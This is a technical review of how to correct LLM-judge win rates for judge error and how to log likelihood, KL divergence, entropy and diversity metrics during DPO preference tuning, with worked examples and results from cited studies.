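With 433 prompts, a reported win rate of 60%, and 100 labelled pairs of each kind, the corrected win rate is 50% ± 11.8 points. The raw win rate has a margin of only ±4.6 points, but that margin is centred on a figure that has not been corrected for the judge's errors. Unlimited judge verdicts would remove only the first term of the variance, leaving a margin of ±8.9 points on the corrected win rate.

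Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide for a judge with these error rates. In their example, the reported win rate of 30% corresponds to a true win rate of zero, so the interval is cut off at zero. The same formula gives about 640 labels for a true win rate near 50%, where most comparisons between similar models fall.

Dividing the labels unevenly between true wins and true losses can shorten the interval. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot set and then collect more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. A developer can only partly control the division, because nobody knows whether a pair is a true win until a person has judged it.

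Lee and colleagues tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge six models' responses. They estimated the judge's error rates from 10% of the votes and repeated this with 100 random splits. Their 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to tell two neighbouring checkpoints apart.

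Human labels can also be averaged directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than that average, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and just above that threshold the corrected judge is more precise only for win rates near 50%. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 only just reached that level of agreement with experts, with ties excluded. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

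### Prediction-powered and efficient estimators

Other estimators use the same labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the judge's win rate is from the human one on the labelled pairs, and subtracts that error from the judge's win rate on the other pairs. If the win rate on the labelled pairs is 62% by the judge's labels and 51% by human labels, the judge's figure is 11 points too high. PPI then corrects a judge win rate of 60% on the other pairs to 49%.

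PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge contributes:

θ = (human win rate on labelled pairs) + λ · (judge's win rate on the rest − judge's win rate on labelled pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the average of the human labels alone. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate, so it gives a poor judge little weight. In the example, a λ of 0.5 gives an estimated win rate of 50%. PPI and PPI++ can also use win probabilities, whereas the correction based on sensitivity and specificity requires yes/no verdicts.

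*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives an estimator with the lowest variance possible in large samples. It replaces each judge verdict with the share of human wins among labelled pairs that received that verdict, then corrects for any remaining error on the labelled pairs. With the judge from the previous example and a true win rate of 50%, people label as wins 75% of the pairs the judge marks as wins and 12.5% of those it marks as losses. The judge marks 60% of pairs as wins, so the estimate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.50. For yes/no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is equally precise in large samples.

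The variance formulas in that paper show what each method requires. For the same judge, with unlimited judge verdicts and randomly chosen labelled pairs, a margin of ±5 points takes about this many human labels:

| Method | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 640 |
| Human labels alone | 380 |
| PPI | 290 |
| PPI++ or the efficient estimator | 240 |

With a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the best methods need 37.5% fewer human labels than they would without a judge. The fraction saved equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. At 0.375, this judge falls just short of being worth using.

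Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled (41 to 49 per pairing) and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows how each method's 90% intervals performed.

| Method | Intervals containing the true win rate | Average width in points |
|---|---|---|
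| Raw judge | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| PPI | Slightly over 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | About 90% | 27 to 30 |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. Even the best methods did not clearly beat the human votes alone, since averaging 41 to 49 votes gives a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were too inaccurate on these closely matched models to add much. A judge with a higher squared correlation would help, as would a larger set of human labels, which would let PPI++ estimate λ more reliably.

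### Labels from a different set of responses

Developers often want to reuse labels they collected earlier, so precision isn't the only consideration. Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan–Gladen correction because, unlike the other methods, it stays accurate when the true win rate differs between the labelled pairs and the new ones, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

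For example, a developer might have labels for an earlier model that won 75% of the time. At that win rate, the judge's two kinds of error cancel, so the PPI correction is zero. If a new model has a true win rate of 50%, the judge reports 60%. PPI leaves that estimate unchanged, while the Rogan–Gladen correction returns 50%.

The argument depends on the judge's error rates staying constant, which is doubtful. A change in the true win rate often means that the models have become closer or further apart in quality. Judges agree with people less often on closely matched models, so the error rates are likely to change too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could also change them. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, which would take more labels.

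The estimates in the Claude comparison also varied between pairings. Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated GPT-4o-mini's specificity at 0.74 against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 against Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from only a few dozen labelled pairs, so some of the variation may be due to chance. The researchers leave the effect of such shifts on their own estimators to future work.

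Labeling a random sample of the pairs being evaluated, when a developer can do so, mostly resolves the dispute. PPI is then unbiased even if the judge's errors depend on length, style or difficulty, and PPI++ gives shorter intervals. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) proposes this kind of design for win rates, with a cheap judge on every prompt and trusted labels on a small subset. The Rogan–Gladen correction is mainly useful when new labels are unavailable and evidence suggests the judge's error rates have not changed.

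### Error rates that differ between models

Reusing one set of error rates is most dangerous when comparing two models. Suppose two checkpoints both have a true win rate of 50%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for the first checkpoint but 0.6 for the second, whose padded answers get more false wins. The measured win rates are 60% and 65%. Correcting both with the first checkpoint's error rates gives 50% and 58.3%, so the correction increases the false gain from 5 points to 8.3.

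This happens because the correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by J restores real differences that the judge has shrunk, but it also enlarges differences that come from the judge's bias.

Fiedler found this failure when two judges graded answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The judges marked each answer right or wrong rather than comparing pairs. The table shows estimates of Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with Mistral Large as judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

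| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

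In biology, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead by 33 points and understated the uncertainty. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead so much that the interval excluded the true value.

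Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, that is strong evidence against sharing error rates, but sharing isn't necessarily safe if it includes zero. In mathematics, J was 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a lead that did not exist. Computing J for both models also requires human labels for both, so much of the labeling that sharing would save has to be done anyway.

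Judge scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated studies that use raw judge scores to test for a difference between conditions. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error. Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, applies PPI-based corrections to common tests, but it does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

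### Choosing the right test of a judge

Developers often validate a judge by measuring the correlation between its scores and trusted scores over all responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that this measure can mislead. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, then compared its highest-scoring response for each prompt with the dataset's reference scores. The correlation over all responses was a respectable 0.47.

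The study also measured how much the judge's choices helped:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice)

Choosing responses with the judge recovered only 21% of the quality gain that always choosing the best response would give over random choice. For example, if the four responses to a prompt had qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice would average 0.74, and recovering 21% of the gap to 0.90 would raise that to about 0.78. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

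The correlation was high mainly because some prompts had better responses than others overall. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Recognising that all four responses to a prompt are poor doesn't help anyone choose among them. The correlation within prompts was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time.

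On 7,000 matched pairs, asking GPT-5 which response was better, instead of scoring each one separately, reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, 500 of these pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflated the overall figures. The gains were also less consistent when there were four responses to choose from.

A win rate is computed by comparing responses to the same prompt, so its judge should be validated on such pairs, and they should be about as close in quality as the pairs in the evaluation. A judge that is often wrong on single prompts can still rank models well when its verdicts are averaged over many prompts, provided its errors don't favour particular models.

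### Rankings compared with benchmark accuracy

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested such rankings against known answers instead of human opinion. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science, factual knowledge and reasoning, and removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was given two models' answers, but not the reference answer, and chose the one it was more confident was right. They then ranked the 10 to 27 models on each benchmark with a Bradley–Terry fit.

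The pairwise rankings closely matched the rankings by accuracy, with rank correlations above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks. On these four, 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the judge often couldn't answer, 20% were in the wrong order. When the same judge instead marked each answer right or wrong, 38% were in the wrong order. Pairwise judging can therefore rank models on questions too hard for the judge to grade.

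In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. Remeli and Hardt found that a ranking based only on these comparisons still agreed fairly well with accuracy (Kendall's τ of 0.68, compared with 0.8 for all comparisons), even though the judge might be expected to choose by style alone in such cases. They traced part of the judge's preference to "echo", text that an answer repeats after its final result. Changing the echo moved the judge's probability of preferring one answer from 0.81 to 0.29. The effect disappeared when only one of the answers was right.

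This evidence for win rates is encouraging, but it comes from easier conditions than a typical preference-tuning run. Correctness is only one part of what people want from an open-ended answer. Remeli and Hardt also kept only models whose accuracies differed by at least one percentage point, and most differed by much more than two checkpoints from one run would. They report that this filter had little effect on the correlations. Even so, any models ranked in the wrong order are likely to be ones with similar accuracies.

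### Predicting the results of preference tuning

A reward model's ability to rank finished models is a poor guide to how well tuning will work on data it selects. Frick, Li and colleagues found this in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. They took 8,000 prompts with 16 responses each from Llama 3.1 8B, used nine reward models to pick the chosen and rejected responses, and ran DPO on each of the nine resulting datasets. They then put the tuned models on Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes.

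The best predictor of a tuned model's Arena score was its reward model's accuracy on individual pairs that people had judged. The reward model's accuracy at ranking whole models had almost no correlation with that score. For example, on hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked models much as people did (a correlation of 0.95) but picked the preferred response in only 57% of pairs. The model tuned with it scored 1173, no better than the original model's 1178. Athene-RM-70B ranked models slightly less well (0.93) but picked the preferred response in 67% of pairs, and the model tuned with it scored 1216.

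A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts also predicted the results better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one category. The correlations are uncertain because there were only nine reward models, and several of the tuned models were too close to tell apart. The results still support testing a judge for its intended use, which means checking its accuracy on individual pairs if it will label training data and its ranking of models if it will evaluate them.

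### Judges and newer models

A judge that passed its tests can become less accurate when the models it judges improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three training methods to train three open models to judge answers to difficult mathematics problems. Each pair of answers came from the same model, and one was right and the other wrong. Some judges were trained on answers from weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

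All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop may occur because a strong model's mistakes can be harder to spot, not because the training data is old. A second comparison controls for this difficulty by testing both sets of judges on the same strong answers. The judges trained on strong answers did better in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and remained about as good at judging the weaker models.

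New questions caused larger problems. Judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions they had not seen than on new answers to questions from their training data, and accuracy dropped in 17 of 18 combinations. A validation set that shares questions with the judge's training data can therefore overstate the judge's accuracy in use.

Singh and colleagues did not test general-purpose models that judge from a prompt alone, so their figures don't show how quickly such judges become outdated. Reward models are more like the judges they studied, because both learn from a fixed collection of responses. Preference tuning changes the tuned model's responses as training proceeds, so labels from the first checkpoint may not describe the judge's errors on the last. A developer should therefore save part of the labelling budget for pairs from late in the run.

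## Recording likelihood and diversity during training

To compare win rates with likelihood and diversity, a developer needs to measure all three at the same checkpoints. The likelihood statistics require a fixed set of preference pairs held out from training, because a model can memorise the pairs it trains on. Most diversity statistics require each checkpoint to generate new responses to a fixed set of prompts.

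Training software already logs some of these statistics. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source tool, lists the following:

| Name in the log | Meaning |
|---|---|
| logps/chosen, logps/rejected | Log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses |
| rewards/chosen, rewards/rejected | β times the log-ratio between the tuned model and the reference model |
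| rewards/margins | The chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's |
| rewards/accuracies | Share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward |
| entropy | Average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities |
| mean_token_accuracy | Share of tokens in the chosen response that the model ranks as most likely |

The "rewards" here come from the DPO formula, not from a separate reward model. The list doesn't include ranking accuracy, top-k mass, KL divergence or any statistic on text the model has written, so a developer has to add these.

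### One preference pair measured in several ways

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50. The table gives their log-likelihoods before and after some DPO training, with β = 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, sum | −160 | −50 | −110 |
| Reference model, per-token average | −0.80 | −1.00 | +0.20 |
| Tuned model, sum | −170 | −65 | −105 |
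| Tuned model, per-token average | −0.85 | −1.30 | +0.45 |
| Log-ratio of the sums | −10 | −15 | +5 |
| DPO reward | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

Both models here assign a higher total log-probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one, but dividing by the number of tokens (length normalisation) reverses the ranking.

The loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.474 even though the chosen response has become less likely. This is called likelihood displacement. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

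"Margin" can refer to several numbers. The raw margin starts at the value the reference model gives it, whereas the reward margin always starts at zero. The reward margin also includes a factor of β, so comparing runs with different values of β requires dividing it by β first. Shi and colleagues reported raw margins between per-token averages, without subtracting the reference model's likelihoods.

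The name of a logged metric may not make clear whether log-probabilities were summed or averaged over the tokens in each response. The documentation defines logps/chosen as the average log-probability of the tokens in the chosen response, which could mean an average over tokens, or a sum for each response that is then averaged over responses. Readers can usually tell which is meant from the size of the values, since sums for responses of several hundred tokens tend to run into the hundreds.

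The average over the dataset can also weight either responses or tokens equally. Suppose one response has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, and another has 190 tokens with an average of −0.5. The mean of the two averages is −1.25, but the mean over all 200 tokens is −0.58. Averaging over tokens gives long responses more weight, so the two methods can show different trends if training affects long and short responses differently.

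### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Ranking accuracy compares the two responses' likelihoods under the tuned model, while DPO reward accuracy compares their rewards, which are based on log-ratios to the reference model. The pair in the table is correct by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy when log-likelihoods are summed.

Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy differ most clearly at the start of training. Every reward is then exactly zero, so no chosen response has a higher reward than the rejected one, and reward accuracy is 0%. Ranking accuracy starts at the reference model's value. If reward accuracy later rises to 70%, training has moved most pairs in the intended direction, but the model does not necessarily rank 70% of them correctly. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice, because developers generate text from the tuned model's probabilities,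 not from their ratio to the reference model's.

Finished models have low ranking accuracy. Zephyr-7B-DPO and three other open models scored 40% to 42% using the summed log-likelihood of each response and 53% to 54% using the average log-likelihood per token.

To show what score to expect, Chen and colleagues derived the margin that perfect training would produce. If a share α of people prefer the chosen response,

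ideal margin = reference model's margin + (1/β) · log( α / (1 − α) )

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the second term is 13.9. The pair in the table would end at −96, so even a perfectly trained model would rank it wrongly by the sum. With β = 0.01, the term is 139 and the ranking would be correct. For the four models, the median ideal accuracy across values of β was 93% to 99% by the sum, so perfect training would avoid most of their errors. The calculation requires several human votes per pair, which most datasets lack.

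### KL divergence from the reference model

KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. With π for the tuned model and π₀ for the reference model, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over responses y drawn from π

KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The responses used to estimate it must come from the tuned model, so the average log-ratio on a dataset's chosen responses is not a KL divergence. In the table above, that average is −10, and KL divergence cannot be negative. The developer should also sample at a temperature of 1 without top-p, because other settings change the distribution that the responses come from.

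Consider one position where three tokens could come next. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. There are three ways to estimate the divergence at this position:

- **Log-ratio of the sampled token.** This is −0.56, 0.56 or 0.92, depending on which token the model draws. The average over many draws is 0.20, but a single draw can be far off and even negative.
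- **The K3 estimator.** With r as the reference probability divided by the tuned one, it computes (r − 1) − log r for the sampled token. The three possible values are 0.19, 0.13 and 0.32. They also average 0.20, but they vary less and are never negative.
- **Exact sum over the vocabulary.** Weighting the three log-ratios by the tuned model's probabilities gives 0.20 directly.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the exact sum at every position of a sampled response. The term at each position then no longer depends on which token was drawn there, though the result still depends on which responses were sampled. Both models already compute the necessary probabilities when they process the response.

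The KL divergence also depends on its direction. KL(π₀ ‖ π) averages over text from the reference model, and Nguyen and colleagues estimated it with K3 as part of one of their training methods. If the tuned model's probabilities move further, to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, KL(π ‖ π₀) is 1.19 and KL(π₀ ‖ π) is 1.62. A log should therefore record the direction. It should also record whether the figure is per token or per response, because the total for a response grows with its length.

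### Top-k entropy and top-k mass

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Shi and colleagues computed it over the ten most likely tokens as a cheap substitute for per-input diversity, which would normally require several responses to each prompt:

H = −Σ qᵢ · log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability of the i-th most likely token, and the logarithm to base 2 gives a result in bits. Suppose the first of the three tokens above is the one in the chosen response, and training keeps making it less likely:

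| Chosen token | Other two tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20, 0.10 | 1.16 bits |
| 0.40 | 0.35, 0.25 | 1.56 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.57 bits |

Entropy rises while the chosen token's lead in probability shrinks, then falls once another token becomes much more likely than the rest. This reversal is why entropy can serve as a warning sign. However, entropy doesn't depend on which token is most likely. It would also be 0.57 bits if the chosen token had a probability of 0.90, so a developer has to read it together with chosen likelihood or token accuracy.

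Shi and colleagues give the maximum entropy as 1, but their formula uses base-2 logarithms over ten tokens, so its maximum is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Dividing by log₂ 10, or using base-10 logarithms, would make the maximum 1. A threshold from one scale would be meaningless on the other, so anyone reusing a published value has to check which scale it is on.

**Renormalisation.** The ten most likely tokens rarely hold all the probability. Their total is the top-k mass, M. Renormalising means dividing each of the ten probabilities by M so that they add up to 1 before computing the entropy. Without this step, the result mixes the evenness of the ten tokens with their total:

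unnormalised sum = M · H − M · log₂ M

If ten tokens have a probability of 0.1 each, M is 1 and both versions of the entropy are 3.32 bits. If each probability falls to 0.05, M falls to 0.5. The renormalised entropy stays at 3.32 bits because the ten tokens are still equally likely, but the unnormalised sum falls to 2.16. A developer tracking the unnormalised sum would see entropy fall, although the only change was that probability had moved outside the top ten. After renormalisation, entropy measures only how evenly probability is spread among the top tokens, and top-k mass measures how much they hold in total.

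The "entropy" in a standard training log usually covers the whole vocabulary, so it may rise while an unnormalised top-10 figure falls. If the other 0.5 of the probability in this example is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, the full entropy is 9.3 bits.

Next-token probabilities depend on the preceding text. A developer can take that text from the chosen responses, which stay the same at every checkpoint, or from responses the model writes itself. The definition used by Shi and colleagues does not specify which to use, because it refers only to the model's next-token distribution. Chosen responses make checkpoints easier to compare and don't require generating new text, while the model's own responses show how varied its choices are in use.

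Decoding settings can make the output less varied than the entropy suggests. With the temperature and top-p that Shi and colleagues used, the model would always pick the most likely token in the first row of the table, despite an entropy of 1.16 bits. High entropy may also come from a choice between "Ten" and "10", which doesn't affect the meaning.

### Distinct n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. The distinct score is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number, so a text that repeats itself scores low. Shi and colleagues measured cross-input diversity by computing a version of this score across responses to different prompts, for each n from 1 to 5, and averaging the results.

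The plain score penalises length, because the longer a text runs, the more of its words have already appeared. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) to correct for this. For single tokens, with N different tokens out of C in total and a vocabulary of size V,

EAD = N / ( V · [ 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C ] )

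The denominator is the number of different tokens expected if all C tokens were drawn at random with equal probability. With a vocabulary of 30,522, it is 984 for a text of 1,000 tokens but 8,527 for one of 10,000, because random draws repeat more often as the text gets longer. A set of responses with 10,000 tokens, of which 3,000 are different, has a plain score of 0.30 and an EAD of 0.35. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the EAD would be 0.31, so EAD scores are comparable across checkpoints only if the vocabulary size stays the same.

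In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, two dialogue models had the same plain score, 2.35, although their responses averaged 9.9 and 8.7 tokens. The model with longer responses had the higher EAD (5.23 against 4.80), and human raters also judged it more diverse. Across ten models, the rank correlation with human ratings was higher for EAD than for the plain score, at 0.62 against 0.42 on one dataset and 0.65 against 0.62 on another. With so few models, even the larger gain is uncertain.

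EAD doesn't remove the length effect completely, because some words are much more common than others. Liu and colleagues found that EAD still declined with length on Twitter data, and they advise checking for this before using it. A developer can check by cutting a fixed set of human-written responses to several lengths and computing EAD at each length. This check is particularly useful in preference tuning, where responses often get longer during training.

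*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets an EAD near 0 as heavy repetition and one near 1 as a broad vocabulary for the text's length. A string of random tokens would also score about 1, so a high EAD does not indicate quality.

The result also depends on which responses go into the count. Suppose a model writes the same 100-word answer five times, and the answer has 70 different words. Scoring each answer separately gives a plain distinct score of 0.70, while pooling all five gives 0.14, so only the pooled score reflects the repetition across answers.

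### Similarity between repeated samples

A direct measure of per-input diversity compares several responses to the same prompt. Karouzos and colleagues took 500 summarisation prompts and sampled 16 responses to each at a temperature of 1. They then used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a vector (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction, and

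semantic diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses

Sixteen responses per prompt make 120 pairs. Semantic diversity was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.24 after DPO. It fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 when the researchers tuned models, without reinforcement learning, on data in which the preferred summaries came from a larger model. In that case, EAD fell from 0.86 to 0.51.

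They also measured logical diversity with a model that estimates the probability that one sentence implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is 1 minus the average of the first probability minus the second, so a score above 1 means that contradiction is more probable than implication on average. More diversity is not better here, because summaries of the same article should agree.

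Comparing responses to the same prompt can miss repetition across prompts. The models tuned on the larger model's summaries often opened with "The article discusses" and continued with stock phrases, whatever the subject. Karouzos and colleagues found this template in about 10% of these models' summaries, compared with about 0.2% of human-written ones. A model could use the template in every summary and still vary the rest, so it also helps to use cross-input measures or count recurring phrases.

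Recording several measures of diversity also helps because any one of them can understate a loss. Nguyen and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 100 prompts and recorded the distinct score for single words, the entropy of the model's predictions and self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the responses share. One DPO variant, TIS-DPO, had the lowest entropy and the highest self-BLEU of all the methods tested, but the distinct score alone did not fully show this loss of diversity.

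Response length can distort any of these measures, so the log should include it too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) checked for this across 15 tasks and found that length did not explain why base models were more diverse than their tuned versions. Models with low diversity on one task also tended to have low diversity on the others, which suggests that a modest set of prompts can reveal a general decline.

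Following the repeated-sampling protocol of Karouzos and colleagues at each of the 39 checkpoints in a run like Shi and colleagues' would take 312,000 responses. Likelihoods, top-k entropy and top-k mass require only one pass over the fixed pairs, so a developer can record them every 50 steps and sample repeatedly at only a few checkpoints, including the reference model. The reference model's likelihoods never change, so they need to be calculated only once. If the developer stores each token's log-probability and every generated response, they can later switch between sums and averages, or try another diversity measure, without running the checkpoints again.

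## Correlating win probability with likelihood

Three papers from 2024 plotted win rate against a statistic logged during training. Shi and colleagues used chosen likelihood, and Chen and colleagues used ranking accuracy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, mainly used KL divergence from the reference model. In all three, the win rate improved over part of the range and then got worse.

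| | Shi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Command R, 7B and 35B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B |
| Losses | DPO, IPO and hinge | DPO and a variant of it | DPO, IPO and hinge |
| Training data | UltraFeedback and a private dataset | HH-RLHF | Reddit posts with summaries |
| Judge | Closed reward model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Main opponent | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Reference model | Human-written summaries |
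| Evaluation set | 433 prompts | 500 responses | 256 prompts |

### Chosen likelihood and win probability

Shi and colleagues trained two models from Cohere with 18 combinations of loss and setting. Their private dataset had over 100,000 preference pairs, including conversations in several languages, code, safety and tool use. Each run made one pass through its data.

The main plot shows one point for every 500 training steps, with the average chosen likelihood on one axis and the win probability against GPT-3.5-Turbo on the other. A quadratic curve fitted these points better than a straight line. Its root mean square error, which measures the typical distance between the points and the curve, was 24.42% lower for the 7B model and 25.78% lower for the 35B model, equivalent to reductions of 43% and 45% in squared error. Plots for the other four opponents looked similar.

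Shi and colleagues also plotted the win probability of checkpoints taken every 50 steps against the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses. The best checkpoint often had middling likelihoods. This suggests that separating the two isn't all that matters, since the best checkpoint would then combine a high chosen likelihood with a low rejected one.

The settings that produced the largest likelihood margins did not produce the highest win probabilities either. In DPO and IPO runs where the margin had become very large, win probability could fall after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through training.

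**Adding a likelihood loss.** Some developers try to stop chosen responses from becoming less likely by adding a second term to the training loss:

total loss = DPO loss − λ · log π(y⁺ | x)

The weight λ controls how strongly an extra term in training rewards a high chosen likelihood. Shi and colleagues, who report that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron used a term of this kind, tested four weights at each of three values of β. The win probability barely changed when the term had little effect on the chosen likelihood, and it could end up lower when the term raised that likelihood. In the 35B model, runs with similar likelihoods also tended to have similar win probabilities throughout training.

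This is stronger evidence than the main plot, because the researchers changed the likelihood deliberately while holding β fixed. It still doesn't isolate likelihood, since the extra term also changes what the model learns to write.

Scores on factual questions rose with chosen likelihood. Shi and colleagues used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions Open and 7,993 from TriviaQA, and scored each answer by the words it shared with the reference answer, which favours short answers. When asked where Dakar is, a high-likelihood model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%, while a middling-likelihood model gave a correct two-sentence description and scored 8.7%. Shorter answers could therefore explain part of the trend, but the trend was similar when GPT-4o marked the 7B model's answers to Natural Questions as right or wrong. The best checkpoint for open-ended requests may not be the best for recalling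 facts.

Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between chosen likelihood and the average length of the model's responses (−0.114, p = 0.266 for the 7B model; 0.198, p = 0.173 for the 35B model). These p-values imply about 97 and 49 data points. Even if all the points were independent, the 95% intervals would run from −0.31 to 0.09 and from −0.09 to 0.45, so a moderate correlation is still possible, especially for the larger model. The test also measures only linear relationships, and it doesn't show whether the reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

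### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues first followed one DPO run up to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They compared ranking accuracy and win rate with how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values. Both measures rose while that distance was small, but then the win rate against the reference model fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The test loss was still falling as the win rate dropped, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the drop.

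They then changed how strongly the reference model influences training. With c as the log-ratio by which the reference model favours the rejected response, their modified loss is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)) + γc ] )

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model. In the egg example, where c is log 2 and β is 0.1, the model ranks the pair correctly once the loss falls to 0.693 with γ = 0, 0.659 with γ = 1, or 0.626 with γ = 2. So a smaller γ makes it easier to correct the reference model's mistakes.

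Chen and colleagues trained models with nine values of γ between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction at values of 1.25 or higher, where the reference model's influence stayed strong. As in the first experiment, the two measures moved together among models that stayed close to their starting weights and diverged among those that moved further away.

These experiments used only one model size and one dataset. With 500 responses, a win rate near 50% has a margin of ±4.4 points, so a small decline between two checkpoints could be due to chance. Ranking accuracy also rose only modestly during the DPO run, which leaves little variation to compare with the win rate. The results still show that a model can get better at ranking a dataset's responses while its win rate falls.

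### KL divergence and win rate

Rafailov and colleagues had the largest set of runs. They trained three sizes of Pythia model with three losses and seven values of β, 63 combinations in all, and evaluated four intermediate checkpoints from each run. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model.

Win rate generally rose with KL divergence at first and then fell. Runs that moved furthest from the reference model often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The 1B model started to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so its margin of error is about ±6 points, but the same shape appeared with all three losses. It also appeared with Gemma 2 2B trained on HH-RLHF.

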